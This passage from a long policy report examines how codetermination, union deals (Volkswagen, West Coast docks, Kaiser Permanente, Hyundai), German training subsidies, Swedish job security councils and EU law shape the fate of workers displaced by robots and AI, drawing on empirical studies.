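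Jäger and Schoefer give three reasons for the small effects. Worker members are nearly always in the minority, many European workplaces already consult their staff informally, and industry pay agreements and labour law may already deal with the problems that board seats would address. If the first reason matters most, the effects should be larger where workers have more board votes.

These studies measure capital, pay, productivity and jobs, but not whether a machine took over a worker's tasks or whether the firm retrained that worker. To find out, researchers could apply the 1994 comparison to robot or software purchases and follow the affected workers, as Findeisen and colleagues did for works councils. But only 229 stock corporations are near the cutoff, so too few may have automated at any one time to give a clear answer.

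### Volkswagen in 2026

Worker members hold an unusually strong position on Volkswagen's supervisory board. The state of Lower Saxony owns 20% of the company and has seats on the board, where unions and the state together hold a majority, according to Amann, Steitz and Dey in *Volkswagen flags 50,000 job cuts across group as board approves turnaround plan*. A special law also requires a majority of the board to approve plant closures. In 2022 the chief executive, Herbert Diess, stepped down after repeated clashes with labour representatives over restructuring, according to Reuters' *Volkswagen's road to restructuring*.

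In June 2026, sources disclosed a management plan that could double the company's planned job cuts, shut four plants, and move the passenger car and components businesses into separate legal entities. The supervisory board did not adopt the plan in July, because the worker members and Lower Saxony opposed it. Management then considered calling an extraordinary shareholders' meeting to get the plan approved. On 3 September the board unanimously approved a version of it.

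Labour conceded a great deal, including a further reduction that Volkswagen Group put at about 50,000 positions worldwide, managers included, on top of the 50,000 already agreed. The board acknowledged that the company's European plants could build over 500,000 more vehicles a year than it can sell. It also accepted that the company can't currently secure competitive work for the plants in Emden, Zwickau, Hanover and Neckarsulm after various dates between 2031 and 2034. The board agreed to limit its approval rights to measures that matter for the whole group. This limit could outlast the job cuts, since worker members lose influence over any decision that no longer has to come before the board.

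In return, labour kept the passenger car and components businesses inside the company. *Einigung bei VW* (trend.at, 2026) reported that Christiane Benner, head of the union IG Metall, and Daniela Cavallo, chair of the group works council, called this a successful defence against an attack on codetermination. They also stressed that the board had not decided to close any plant. Management must now produce a plan for the European plants by the end of June 2027, and it is looking into other uses for the four at risk. The result is weaker than it sounds, because a plant with no model to build can close later with little resistance. *‘Much better than feared outcome’* (McHugh, 2026) reported that Volkswagen's shares rose 6% the day after the decision, partly from relief that the two sides had avoided a bigger conflict.

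Worker members and the state together held a majority, but the worker members accepted the job cuts after delaying the plan by two months and changing some of its terms. The company's weak position explains much of this. Its operating margin was 3.8% in the first half of 2026, against a target of 9% for 2030, according to Reuters' *Factbox-Main points of Volkswagen's restructuring plan*. Chinese rivals were taking its customers, and US tariffs made its exports more expensive.

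Automation was at most a small part of Volkswagen's official explanation. The company mentioned "technological change" after global competition and shifting demand, and gave no figure for jobs that machines or software would take over. This matters for retraining because a firm with too many factories has few vacancies to retrain people for. A profitable firm that automates could spend the savings on keeping its workers, but Volkswagen's worker board members had no such savings to bargain over.

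## What have employers, unions and governments agreed to in return for job security?

In 1960, dock employers on the US West Coast promised to keep their existing longshoremen in return for the freedom to mechanise. They had savings large enough to share, which Volkswagen lacked in 2026. The recent agreements on AI at Kaiser Permanente and on humanoid robots at Hyundai promise workers less. They give unions information and regular talks, but no new guarantee against job loss. Germany and Sweden spread the cost beyond the firm that automates. Germany subsidises training inside the firm, and Sweden helps dismissed workers find jobs at other firms.

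| Arrangement | What the employer gains | What workers gain | Who pays | How disputes end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Coast docks, 1960 | Freedom to mechanise and drop work rules | No layoffs, guaranteed pay and early retirement for fully registered men | Employers, through a fund | Binding arbitration |
| Kaiser Permanente, 2025 | Freedom to introduce AI after discussion | A hearing, on top of an older promise against layoffs | Kaiser, with a joint trust for training | Local contracts; the task force can only recommend |
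| Hyundai, 2026 | Union acceptance that robots are necessary | Information, talks about jobs, 500 new hires | Hyundai | More talks, or a strike in a later bargaining round |
| German training allowance, 2024 | Help with wages during training | Part of lost pay, and the prospect of a job in the firm | The state and the firm | Without an agreement there is usually no allowance |
| Swedish job security councils | Easier restructuring | Coaching and training for a new job | All covered employers, through a levy | Employer decides after talks; courts hear unfair dismissals |

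### The West Coast docks

Before 1960, union rules set minimum gang sizes and limited how much longshoremen could lift in one sling load. At some docks, longshoremen took goods that truckers had delivered on pallets, put them on the floor and then loaded them onto pallets again. Harry Bridges, who led the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union, expected employers to wear these rules down one by one, so he preferred to give them up while employers would still offer something in return.

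The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of October 1960 let employers drop work rules and bring in new machines, as long as the work stayed safe and didn't become too heavy. In return, employers paid $5 million a year into a fund for five and a half years, which came to $29 million with an earlier contribution. They also promised not to lay off fully registered men because of mechanisation.

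About $11 million of the fund backed a guarantee of 35 hours' pay a week for these men if machines, rather than a fall in cargo, reduced their work. Most of the rest went to retirement benefits. A man with 25 years' service could collect $7,920 when he retired at 65, or leave at 62 and take the money in monthly payments. The agreement included little about retraining, because the union and the employers jointly ran a hiring hall that could send a man to another ship when a machine replaced him. The guarantee therefore covered the industry's jobs along the coast, and no single company had to find new work for the men it displaced.

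Output per hour rose by roughly 40% in the first five years, after growing slowly in the 1950s. Much of the early gain came from smaller gangs and heavier loads, before containers took over. Bridges complained that employers were making his members work harder when they should have been buying machines. Some of the increase would have come anyway, because shippers were moving more cargo in bulk, but employers seem to have saved several times what they paid into the fund.

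The fully registered men did well too. Cargo grew, partly because of the Vietnam War, so the pay guarantee was never used. When the agreement ran out in 1966, these men divided the unspent money, about $1,200 each. The 1960s are therefore a poor test of the guarantee, because the industry never had to keep paying large numbers of men who had no work.

Later entrants got much less. The ports kept a second register of "B men", who could take only the jobs that fully registered men had left, followed by unregistered casual workers. Neither group had the pay guarantee, so when work was short, employers could do without them and still keep the promise. In 1963 a joint committee of the union and the employers in San Francisco promoted several hundred B men to full registration but struck about 80 off the list, which led to a long lawsuit.

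By 1971 containers were moving work from the docks to inland warehouses, and the union went on strike for 134 days. The contract that followed in 1972 guaranteed fully registered men 36 hours' pay a week and, for the first time, guaranteed B men 18 hours.

### Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, a non-profit American health insurer and hospital group, agreed terms on AI with the Alliance of Health Care Unions in August 2025. The alliance represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes how they reached the agreement.

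Kaiser's unions already had their most valuable protection when the AI group began negotiating. After a wave of strikes in the 1990s, Kaiser and the unions formed a partnership and negotiated an employment and income security agreement, which protects workers against layoffs when Kaiser restructures or changes its technology. Kaiser invested heavily in electronic medical records while the agreement was in force. It still applies, so the AI group's 34 negotiators spent little time on job security, and their text refers to the existing agreement.

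The group discussed retraining. A joint trust that the two sides fund through collective bargaining already pays for courses. Some negotiators thought it worked well for long-term careers but was too slow for workers who had lost their tasks and needed a different job soon. They left that problem to a new task force.

*AI and Technology* (2025), the agreement between Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, gives each side five of the ten seats on a task force. The task force discusses technology that affects at least two of Kaiser's regional markets and recommends how to introduce it, but can't veto a purchase. It can point out gaps in training, but other departments write the training plans. The agreement also calls for Kaiser's more than 3,500 unit-based teams to suggest uses for AI. In these teams, the staff and managers of a department meet to improve how they work.

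The two sides disagreed most about "early involvement". Union negotiators wanted a say from the moment managers decide which problem a new tool should solve. Management sometimes described the start of implementation planning as the earliest realistic point, and raised concerns about confidentiality and the technical knowledge needed to judge a product. One manager warned that a contractual right to take part at "inception" would lead to many grievances, because ideas and pilots start all over the organisation and it would be hard to tell whether the union had joined in time. The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools already in use, but management said this might not be feasible.

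The final text provides for a "forum for early engagement" and leaves the task force to define it. A medical secretary who hears about a system just before it arrives may be able to improve the training or the timetable. But she would have to be involved before Kaiser chooses the product to argue for software that helps her rather than replaces her.

The terms on monitoring are also weak. Kaiser must inform the union, in line with local practice, when it introduces AI to monitor productivity or performance. A German employer would need its works council's consent for the same software. Disputes over this duty are handled under each local contract, because the agreement rules out the national dispute procedure. The duty is part of the opening statement of values, which Kochan and colleagues acknowledge doesn't set clear, enforceable limits.

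The pay talks then nearly ended the partnership. The Alliance's unions went on strike for five days in October 2025, and one of them struck for four weeks early in 2026. In February Kaiser withdrew from national bargaining. The AI terms survived because the two sides attached them to every local contract in March. However, a national task force now has to work with an employer that no longer bargains nationally. Kaiser and the unions agreed to meet within 90 days of ratification to discuss rebuilding the partnership.

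The case study documents the negotiations and has no results yet on jobs, training or the choice of technology. Before he began observing the two sides, Kochan presented a framework for worker involvement to both, and both could comment on a draft. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal* lists as a finding that frontline workers were more open to AI when union representatives they knew reassured them. In the case study, the union side argued this during the talks and management seemed to accept it, but nobody measured how frontline workers reacted.

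### Hyundai

In early 2026, Hyundai Motor's Korean union in effect demanded a veto over robots in its plants, which was much more than Kaiser's unions got. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the humanoid robot Atlas, and in January the group announced plans to use Atlas in car production. The union replied that not a single robot could enter the plants without its agreement.

By June the Hyundai Motor union's demand had become "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). The union also wanted bonuses worth 30% of the previous year's net profit. More than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted for a strike.

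The dispute between Hyundai Motor and its union in the summer of 2026 was probably about pay and retirement rather than robots. On 6 July, the Korean business daily 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026) reported that they were close to a special pact on consulting the union about introducing AI and running electric vehicle plants. The wage talks collapsed two days later. Hürriyet Daily News' *Hyundai Motor begins three-day strike after wage talks fail* (2026) reported that members stopped work for four hours a day from 13 to 15 July over bonuses, pay and a higher retirement age. Further stoppages followed, and on 21 August the union held its first full-day strike in ten years.

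Hyundai and its union reached a deal on 25 August. Members approved it on 31 August, with 61.55% of 31,166 voters in favour, according to 헤럴드경제's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). The deal raises monthly base pay by 100,000 won (about $72) and gives each member large bonuses and 15 shares. The union values the package at around 40 million won per member. Hyundai will also withdraw ten damages and asset-seizure cases against the union. By industry estimates, the company lost about 55,200 vehicles and at least 2.3 trillion won in sales because of the strikes.

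Hyundai Motor and its union both accepted that robotics and "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines, are essential to the company's competitiveness. Management will share information on new projects and discuss employment with the union when Hyundai rolls out new businesses, according to AsiaOne's *Hyundai Motor's union reaches preliminary wage deal, averting more strikes* (2026). The union got neither a veto over robots nor a job guarantee, and the reported terms don't require the discussions to end in agreement. If they fail, the union's main recourse is still a strike, probably in a later bargaining round.

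Hyundai also promised to hire 200 technical workers in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. In *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, 권 and 황 (2026) report an interpretation of the deal as trading the pace of factory change for job security. That interpretation seems to overstate what both sides gained, because the reported terms don't set a pace for introducing robots or promise any existing worker a job.

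The new hires amount to little more than 1% of the union's membership. If people typically stay for 30 years, a workforce of 40,000 loses more than 1,300 a year to retirement, so Hyundai could meet the promise and still shrink its workforce by attrition. The deal would also slow attrition by raising the retirement age above 60 if parliament changes the law. 홍 (2026), in *현대차·기아, 임단협 잠정합의…파업·진통 딛고 '맞손'*, reports that Hyundai is about to redeploy many workers while it rebuilds one of its Korean plants and a production line in another. How it handles those moves may be a better early sign of whether displaced workers keep good jobs than anything in the deal about robots.

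Hyundai plans to introduce Atlas robots first at its non-union plant in Bryan County, Georgia, in 2028. They will start by sorting parts into the order the assembly line needs, and Hyundai wants them to assemble components by 2030. The Korean business site The Investor found no organised opposition among the plant's workers. Only 3.8% of workers in Georgia belong to a union. The plant is also growing, from about 1,200 direct employees when it officially opened in March 2025 to 1,623 in 2026. Jake Rosenfeld, a sociologist at Washington University in St. Louis, told The Investor that with Hyundai hiring, its American workers "aren't primed to worry too much" about new technology.

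A veto in Korea would therefore not have stopped Hyundai from using its first robots in Georgia. The union could have delayed them in Korea while Hyundai learned to use them, but it might later have had to bargain over a cheaper, proven machine. Hyundai may have had reasons other than avoiding the union for choosing Georgia, since the plant is new and the company also plans to build robots in the United States. It is unclear when Atlas will reach Korea. Lee said the group's plan covered major production lines at home and abroad, but The Investor later wrote that Hyundai hadn't announced any deployment in its Korean plants.

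### Germany's training allowance

In all three union agreements, the employer pays for any security workers get. Germany uses public money to help keep workers at the same firm. Since April 2024, a firm going through structural change has been able to send workers on long courses while the employment agency pays them an allowance, the *Qualifizierungsgeld*. It replaces 60% of the net pay they lose during training, or 67% if they have children. The allowance lowers L, the cost of lost working time in the earlier comparison, but not T, the cost of teaching, because the firm pays for the course. The firm can top up the allowance, but if it doesn't, the worker bears part of the cost.

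To receive the money, an employer must train workers for lasting jobs in the same firm. It normally also needs an agreement with its works council or a company-level agreement with a union, though firms with fewer than ten employees are exempt from needing an agreement. This gives a works council something to offer management, because signing the agreement brings public money into the firm. But most German employers have no works council and would first have to negotiate with a union.

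Structural change must also leave at least a fifth of the workforce needing training, or a tenth in firms with fewer than 250 employees. The German insurer with 300 employees and 50 displaced claims clerks would not qualify, because a fifth of its workforce is 60 people. Parliament designed the rule for car suppliers switching to electric vehicles, and it can exclude an office where software takes over the work of one department.

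Few firms have used the allowance so far. Each course must also last more than 120 hours and come from an approved provider. The firm also has to know which jobs it will need to fill in a year or two, which may be hard if it is unsure what its AI system will be able to do by then.

An older set of grants has fewer conditions and doesn't require mass displacement. In firms with fewer than 50 employees, the state can pay the whole cost of a course and up to 75% of wages during it. In firms with 500 or more, it can usually pay up to 25% of the course cost and 25% of wages. Many employers don't know about these grants, which reach tens of thousands of people a year in a country with about 35 million employees in jobs covered by social insurance.

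Christine Singer and Ott Toomet (2013) found modest benefits from an earlier German subsidy for training workers aged 45 and over. Two years later, participants were between 1 and 2.5 percentage points more likely to be in paid work than similar workers, mostly because fewer had left the labour market. Most participants would have been employed anyway, so the state paid for a lot of training that didn't save a job. The subsidy wasn't limited to workers whose tasks a machine had taken over, and the benefit might be larger for that group.

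### Sweden's job security councils

Swedish employers and unions jointly run non-profit job security councils for workers who leave their firms. Despite the name, these councils are unrelated to works councils and don't try to prevent dismissals. The first large one opened in 1974 for white-collar workers in private firms, and a similar one for private blue-collar workers followed in 2004. Covered employers usually pay around 0.3% of their wage bill.

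When a firm makes a worker redundant, the council provides an adviser, often during the notice period. The adviser helps with job applications and may arrange a course or support for starting a business. Some older white-collar workers also get a payment on top of unemployment benefit. In return, unions tend to accept restructuring more readily. Swedish law generally requires firms to dismiss the newest workers first, but a local union can agree to a different order, which lets a firm keep the skills it needs. Employers must negotiate before they make redundancies, but they make the final decision.

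In a bad year, tens of thousands of dismissed workers use the councils, which typically report that eight or nine in ten of those leaving their programmes have found work or begun a course. These figures are weak evidence of how much the councils help, because many clients have recent experience and good qualifications and would have found work without an adviser. Some of the new jobs also pay less than the old ones, and the figures leave out temporary workers, who often don't qualify for full support.

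The levy also gives firms no reason to retrain anyone, because an employer that dismisses 50 clerks pays the same rate as one that dismisses none. For a clerk on €45,000, it would come to about €135 a year. If the councils make unions less likely to fight redundancies, they reduce the cost of dismissal, which in the earlier comparison makes the firm less likely to keep the clerk.

Sweden extended this exchange in October 2022. Employers got looser dismissal rules, including the right to exempt three people from the seniority order. A worker who challenges a dismissal now usually loses the job when the notice period ends, even if the case is still running. In Germany, by contrast, a works council's objection can keep the worker in the job until the court decides. In return for the looser rules, the Swedish state pays people who have worked for at least eight of the previous 14 years up to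 80% of their wage, below a cap, for up to 44 weeks of full-time study.

Workers can apply for this support while they still have a job, so a claims clerk who expects software to take over her work can retrain before anyone dismisses her. So many people applied at the start that the agency handling applications built up a long backlog, and some applicants got an answer only after their course had begun. The support belongs to the worker and doesn't depend on an employer's plan. She can therefore train for a job that her firm doesn't have, but her employer has no duty to keep her when she finishes.

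## Who pays when incumbent workers are protected?

Between 1994 and 2014, robots made German manufacturing workers more likely to stay at their plants and young people less likely to start out in manufacturing. New service jobs roughly offset the lost factory jobs in number. People outside the plants therefore bore much of the adjustment, but not necessarily because institutions protected incumbent workers, since robots might have reduced entry-level jobs even if plants had been free to dismiss workers.

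German plants with works councils hired fewer new workers than other plants while they installed robots. This is the most direct sign that protecting incumbents itself harms outsiders.

### Young people in the robot regions

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, compared 402 German regions. They had no count of robots by region, so they estimated each region's exposure from its industries in 1994. A region with many car workers counted as highly exposed because German carmakers bought a lot of robots. To avoid mistaking a boom in one German industry for an effect of robots, they used only the part of robot growth that adoption in seven other European countries predicted.

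They estimate that each extra robot eliminated about 1.7 manufacturing jobs and added about two jobs elsewhere, though both figures are imprecise. The table shows who held fewer manufacturing jobs and how this differed between regions with above-median and below-median union membership.

| Who holds the job in 2014 | All regions | Stronger unions | Weaker unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 1994 manufacturing worker, at the same plant | +1.7 (0.8) | +2.6 (1.2) | +1.3 (0.8) |
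| A 1994 manufacturing worker, at another manufacturing plant | −2.5 (1.2) | −2.6 (1.3) | −2.9 (1.2) |
| Someone who started work after 1994 | −2.5 (1.4) | −1.3 (1.4) | −4.2 (2.6) |
| Someone from another sector, another region or out of work | −1.4 | −1.2 | −1.7 |
| All manufacturing jobs | −4.7 (2.9) | −2.6 (2.8) | −7.5 (5.4) |

*Effect of one extra robot per 1,000 workers, in jobs per 1,000 manufacturing jobs in 1994. Standard errors in brackets. Source: Dauth and colleagues.*

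New entrants account for just over half of the loss. Incumbents stayed at their plants more often, and three-quarters of that extra retention came from people who had changed occupation, usually to better-paid and less routine work. But incumbents were less likely to be working at a different manufacturing plant (second row). Those who had to leave their employer usually earned less afterwards and didn't easily recover.

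The retention figure is also weak evidence about older workers, because it counts people still at the plant in 2014. By then, anyone who had been over 45 in 1994 had reached the normal retirement age.

How much the young lost is harder to estimate. Many went into services instead of manufacturing, and in the exposed regions more young people had degrees and fewer had completed apprenticeships. Dauth and colleagues think the young may even have gained in the long run, but nobody can observe what these workers would have earned in a factory.

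### Did strong unions push the cost onto outsiders?

The table shows that in regions with stronger unions, the retention effect was twice as large as in regions with weaker unions, and entrants lost less than a third as many jobs. Economists often argue that unions protect insiders at the expense of outsiders, but if that were the whole story, entrants should have lost the most where unions were strong. Incumbents as a group (the sum of the first two rows) lost almost no jobs in regions with stronger unions and about 1.6 jobs per 1,000 in regions with weaker ones.

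Incumbents may have stayed more often, and entrants lost less, in strong-union regions because manufacturers there were more successful and could afford both to keep people and to hire. A less plausible explanation is that plants in those regions bought fewer robots than the study predicts for their industries. That could explain the smaller loss for entrants, but it wouldn't easily explain why incumbents stayed more often. Dauth and colleagues treat union membership as a proxy for several institutions, including works councils, and don't claim that it caused the difference.

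The gaps between the two groups of regions are also no larger than their standard errors, if the two sets of estimates are independent. The study is therefore weak evidence that strong unions help entrants, but somewhat better evidence against the idea that entrants must lose whatever incumbents gain.

### Older workers and the pension system

In *Training or Retiring?*, Bertermann, Dauth and colleagues (2025) used the same regions and the same measure of robots to study two other ways of adjusting. Manufacturing workers were 0.41 percentage points more likely to retire early in a region at the 75th percentile of robot exposure than in one at the 25th, against an average of 16.4%. The study counted workers as early retirees if they left employment for good at 50 or older but before the official retirement age, with no record of death or emigration.

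Bertermann and colleagues conclude that firms and workers passed some of the cost of automation on to the public pension system, but for robots the amount was probably smaller than this suggests. The state was most generous to people who drew unemployment benefit before retiring, and import competition led more people to take this route. Robots mainly led people to retire directly, which normally meant a pension cut large enough to offset the extra years of payments. The retirees may therefore have paid much of the cost, perhaps with help from severance money. The records don't show whether they wanted to retire.

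Bertermann and colleagues find that robots increased training participation in services but not in manufacturing. The effect is tiny. The same comparison between regions gives a difference of 0.037 percentage points, or about one extra worker in 2,700 taking a course each year. The increase came mostly from professional services such as auditing, consulting and research.

The training measure makes even this hard to interpret. It is the national share of workers in each industry who took courses, weighted by each region's initial mix of industries. It can't show whether an accounting firm near a car plant trained more people than one elsewhere, or whether a car plant retrained far more of its staff than the industry average. The lack of an effect in manufacturing therefore doesn't mean that the retained workers learned their new jobs without courses. Some of the robot results also lose statistical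 significance when the standard errors allow for similar industries in different regions.

### Workers at competing firms

If the German insurer's claims software lets it cut premiums, customers may leave a rival that still handles claims by hand. The rival's clerks may then lose their jobs even though no machine has taken over their tasks. The first insurer's works council has no mandate to protect them. The clerks' own council can negotiate a compensation plan, but only within the means of a company that is losing business.

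Something like this seems to have happened in Spanish manufacturing. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2019) followed firms from 1990 to 2016 and found substantial job losses at those that didn't adopt robots. Their VoxEU column on the research, *Robots and firms*, reports that employment at adopting firms rose by around 10%, and that output rose by 20% to 25% within four years. *Robots and Work* describes the same pattern in US manufacturing plants between 2010 and 2022. Employment rose by 15% at plants that adopted robots compared with similar plants that didn't, non-adopters lost jobs, and total industry employment barely changed.

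These comparisons have two weaknesses. If adopters take business from non-adopters, comparing the two counts the same jobs twice, once as a gain and once as a loss, and makes adopters' growth look larger than it was. Adopters were also doing better to begin with. *Robots and Firms* (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021), the journal version of the Spanish study, confirms that stronger firms were more likely to buy robots, and Acemoglu et al. (2025) note in a study of the Netherlands that adopters are often on a different trend from other firms. Some non-adopters would probably have shrunk anyway.

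Still, the direction is plausible, and it limits what any institution inside the automating firm can achieve. A works council could keep every displaced worker employed there while jobs were lost at a rival firm. Sweden's job security councils, which cover workers from any participating employer, would help the rival's clerks as much as the insurer's own. An employer can also start automating at a site the institution doesn't cover, as Hyundai plans to do at its non-union plant in Georgia.

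### Temporary, agency and subcontracted workers

Some outsiders work in the same building. Suppose the insurer's claims department also has ten clerks on fixed-term contracts, ten from an agency and a few cleaners from a contractor. The insurer can let the fixed-term contracts run out and end the agency assignments. The agency clerks may be able to vote for the insurer's works council, but their protection against dismissal applies to the agency, their employer. The cleaners can't vote for that council.

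Protecting permanent staff can even push the agency clerks out of their jobs. German labour courts can treat a job that agency workers do all year round as a vacant post, and the insurer would have to move a displaced permanent clerk into that post before dismissing her. B men and casual workers were a similar buffer on the West Coast docks.

The robot studies would mostly miss job losses among agency workers. The works council study by Findeisen and colleagues covered only production workers who had been at their plant for at least two years before the robots came, and German social security records list agency workers under the agency. The regional study includes newcomers, but it relies on the same kind of records. A plant could let all its agency workers go without changing either study's retention figures. This gap matters more than it once did because temporary and other non-standard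 work has risen markedly in Europe over the past two decades, according to *Employment and working conditions of the most vulnerable workers* (2026) from Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions.

Nearly all the new service jobs in Dauth and colleagues' regional results were in services that firms buy from other firms, including IT, cleaning and security. Some may have been new work, and some may have been old factory jobs that moved to a contractor. Dauth and colleagues consider it conceivable that automation sped up outsourcing. If it did, part of the offsetting gain in services was existing jobs moving to a different employer, probably for lower pay. Goldschmidt and Schmieder found in 2017 that outsourced jobs in Germany paid roughly 10% to 15% less than similar jobs inside the firm.

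### Young workers and AI

In France, young people's chances of a permanent job have worsened most in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026) studied hires and departures up to March 2026 in *Generative AI*. They used a language model to rate how far AI could perform each occupation's tasks. Translators, journalists and economic analysts were among the most exposed.

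Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* (2026) reports that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 have fallen by 28% in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5% in the least exposed since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed group. The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations shrinks with age, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026).

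Permanent jobs also ended less often, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. A hypothetical exposed occupation that used to have 100 young hires and 90 departures a year would now have 72 hires and 69 departures. It would still grow, but more slowly, and newcomers would find far fewer openings. This fits the study's finding that total employment at firms using AI intensively didn't differ significantly from employment at other firms.

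French dismissal law may not explain why the incumbents stay, because the departures include resignations, and people hold on to their jobs when few others are on offer. The United States has a similar pattern with hardly any legal protection. *L'IA touche particulièrement les postes de débutants*, a report by the French site Developpez.com, describes a Stanford University study in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs fell by 19% relative to less exposed ones, without mass layoffs. Experienced workers were largely unaffected. The explanation given is that AI replaces tasks based on theoretical knowledge, while experienced staff have practical know-how. Employers may therefore keep older staff and stop hiring beginners even when the law would let them do the opposite.

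Researchers and lobbyists disagree about whether AI is the cause. In November 2022, hiring was recovering strongly after the pandemic and central banks were raising interest rates. Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations removes whatever affected both equally, but higher interest rates may have hurt technology firms and their suppliers more than hospitals or restaurants.

The best reason to suspect that AI is reducing employment comes from computer programming. According to INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, employment in that industry has been falling in both France and the United States while value added has risen, and young entrants are likely to bear the adjustment. Weak demand would normally reduce both employment and value added. But firms could also have been correcting earlier over-hiring or moving work abroad, and programming is only one industry.

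By contrast, *L'IA détruit des emplois?* (2026), an article from the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, cites a study in which companies that use AI intensively hire more staff, including beginners. As with the robot comparisons, this may be because growing firms are the ones that adopt AI. Even if the finding is correct, young people could lose out overall if those firms take business from others that then stop hiring.

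The age pattern is also disputed. The Irish Times' *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (2026) reported in December that a conference on the future of work was told AI had affected young and mature workers about equally. The French Treasury still considers the net effect on employment uncertain (*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment*, 2026). Hiring of young people in exposed occupations appears to have fallen, at least in France, and AI probably explains some of the fall, but the evidence doesn't yet show how much.

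### Does hiring fall more where dismissal is harder?

A firm that can't cheaply dismiss the clerks whose tasks it has automated can shrink only as people leave, so it will probably stop hiring. Each permanent hire is also riskier if the firm can't reverse it.

None of these studies of young workers compares places with stricter and looser dismissal law, and it isn't clear that anyone has done so for AI. The French and American figures can't substitute for such a comparison because one measures hires and the other employment, and a 28% fall in hires would take years to reduce employment by as much.

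Rigid hiring and firing rules could also help preserve jobs for beginners. Cette and colleagues found that industries with high staff turnover use less AI where these rules are rigid, and a firm that hasn't adopted AI has less reason to stop hiring beginners. A study that counted only permanent hires would also understate how many young people firms hire, because strict dismissal law leads firms to offer them temporary contracts instead.

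## What has happened so far where AI meets these institutions?

Works councils and courts have delayed some AI projects and made some dismissals more expensive. It is much less clear whether they have helped displaced workers keep their jobs. Findeisen and colleagues followed individual workers as their firms bought robots, but nobody seems to have published a comparable study for AI. Surveys of firms mostly show few job losses so far, both where these institutions are strong and where they are weak.

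### What German law allows

A German works council's strongest right is to withhold consent from technology that could monitor staff, and this right covers most AI purchases. Simmons & Simmons' *Germany* (2021), a law firm's guide, notes that most software reveals something about employees' behaviour or performance. An insurer's claims system that records who approved each letter would probably qualify. But the right concerns surveillance and gives the council no say over how many clerks the insurer needs.

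The Works Constitution Act has mentioned AI in three places since 2021. The first requires employers to tell the works council about planned uses of AI. Under the second, a council that has to assess AI no longer has to show that it needs an outside expert, according to the law firm Freshfields. The employer pays for the expert, though the two sides still have to agree on the person and the fee. The third requires the council's consent to guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, even if AI drew them up.

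The council's right to share decisions on training matters most for retraining, but there is little public evidence of how often councils have used it for AI.

Covington, a law firm that advises employers, warns in *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) that these rights can significantly affect timelines and deployment strategies. The CHRO Association, a body for personnel directors, recommends one AI agreement for the whole group or country, with a short addition for each system, so that firms don't negotiate every tool from scratch. It also recommends a permanent joint committee and AI courses for employees and council members. This advice suggests that negotiations take time, but not that they change what happens to displaced workers. Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre on digital society, accepts in heise online's *AI Turbo in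 Operation* that consultation occasionally slows projects down, but considers the time well spent.

Employees can also start using AI without any project for the works council to negotiate over. On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg Labour Court ruled on a global maker of medical technology that let its staff use ChatGPT. Employees used private accounts that they paid for themselves, according to Fingerle and Schubert (2024). The works council sought a temporary injunction, which the court refused. The law firm Bird & Bird reports that the court saw no violation of the council's rights because staff used the tool by choice and only through a browser.

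If the insurer bought company accounts and could read their logs, its council would have a much stronger case. But clerks with private accounts could automate much of their own work before the council had anything to veto. By the time the insurer bought a system, it might already know it needed fewer clerks.

AI can also affect whether a works council exists. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes rulings by regional courts in Cologne and Schleswig-Holstein on delivery companies that direct couriers through an app. The courts decided that a delivery area with no local management doesn't count as an establishment, so its couriers can't elect their own council. They may still be able to vote for a larger unit's council, but it would be further from their work. The same could happen in an office if software replaced the local managers.

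### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act will require employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a "high-risk" AI system on them. That category includes software that helps decide whom to hire, promote or dismiss, or that evaluates performance. It wouldn't usually include software that drafts claims letters, so an employer could automate most of a clerk's job without having to give this notice. The Act leaves national consultation duties in place, according to Freshfields, and in Germany those duties are considerably stronger.

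The notice duty was due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk employment software to December 2027. The same package, the Digital Omnibus, took machinery out of the part of the Act that applies directly, a change that affects forklift drivers more than clerks. The trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) explain in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* that the European Commission has until August 2028 to put equivalent safeguards into the rules for machines.

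The revised European Works Council Directive deals more directly with restructuring. European works councils represent staff in companies with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, including at least 150 in each of two countries. Under the new rules, management must answer the council's opinion in writing, with reasons, before it decides on a measure that affects several countries, and penalties for ignoring the council will be stronger. Governments have until January 2028 to write the changes into national law, and the changes will apply only from January 2029, so *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* (Stan, 2026) is too generous in describing consultation as about to become an enforceable duty in Europe. The 300-person insurer is too small to be covered, and a larger one could still go ahead over the council's objections.

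The planned Quality Jobs Act is at an earlier stage. The Commission consulted unions and employers on five areas until 28 September (European Commission, *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act*, 2026). One is AI and algorithmic management, meaning software that assigns, monitors or evaluates work. Another, which could help displaced workers more, is support for skills and social dialogue when companies adapt to digital and green change. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission hadn't confirmed whether it would propose one directive or several.

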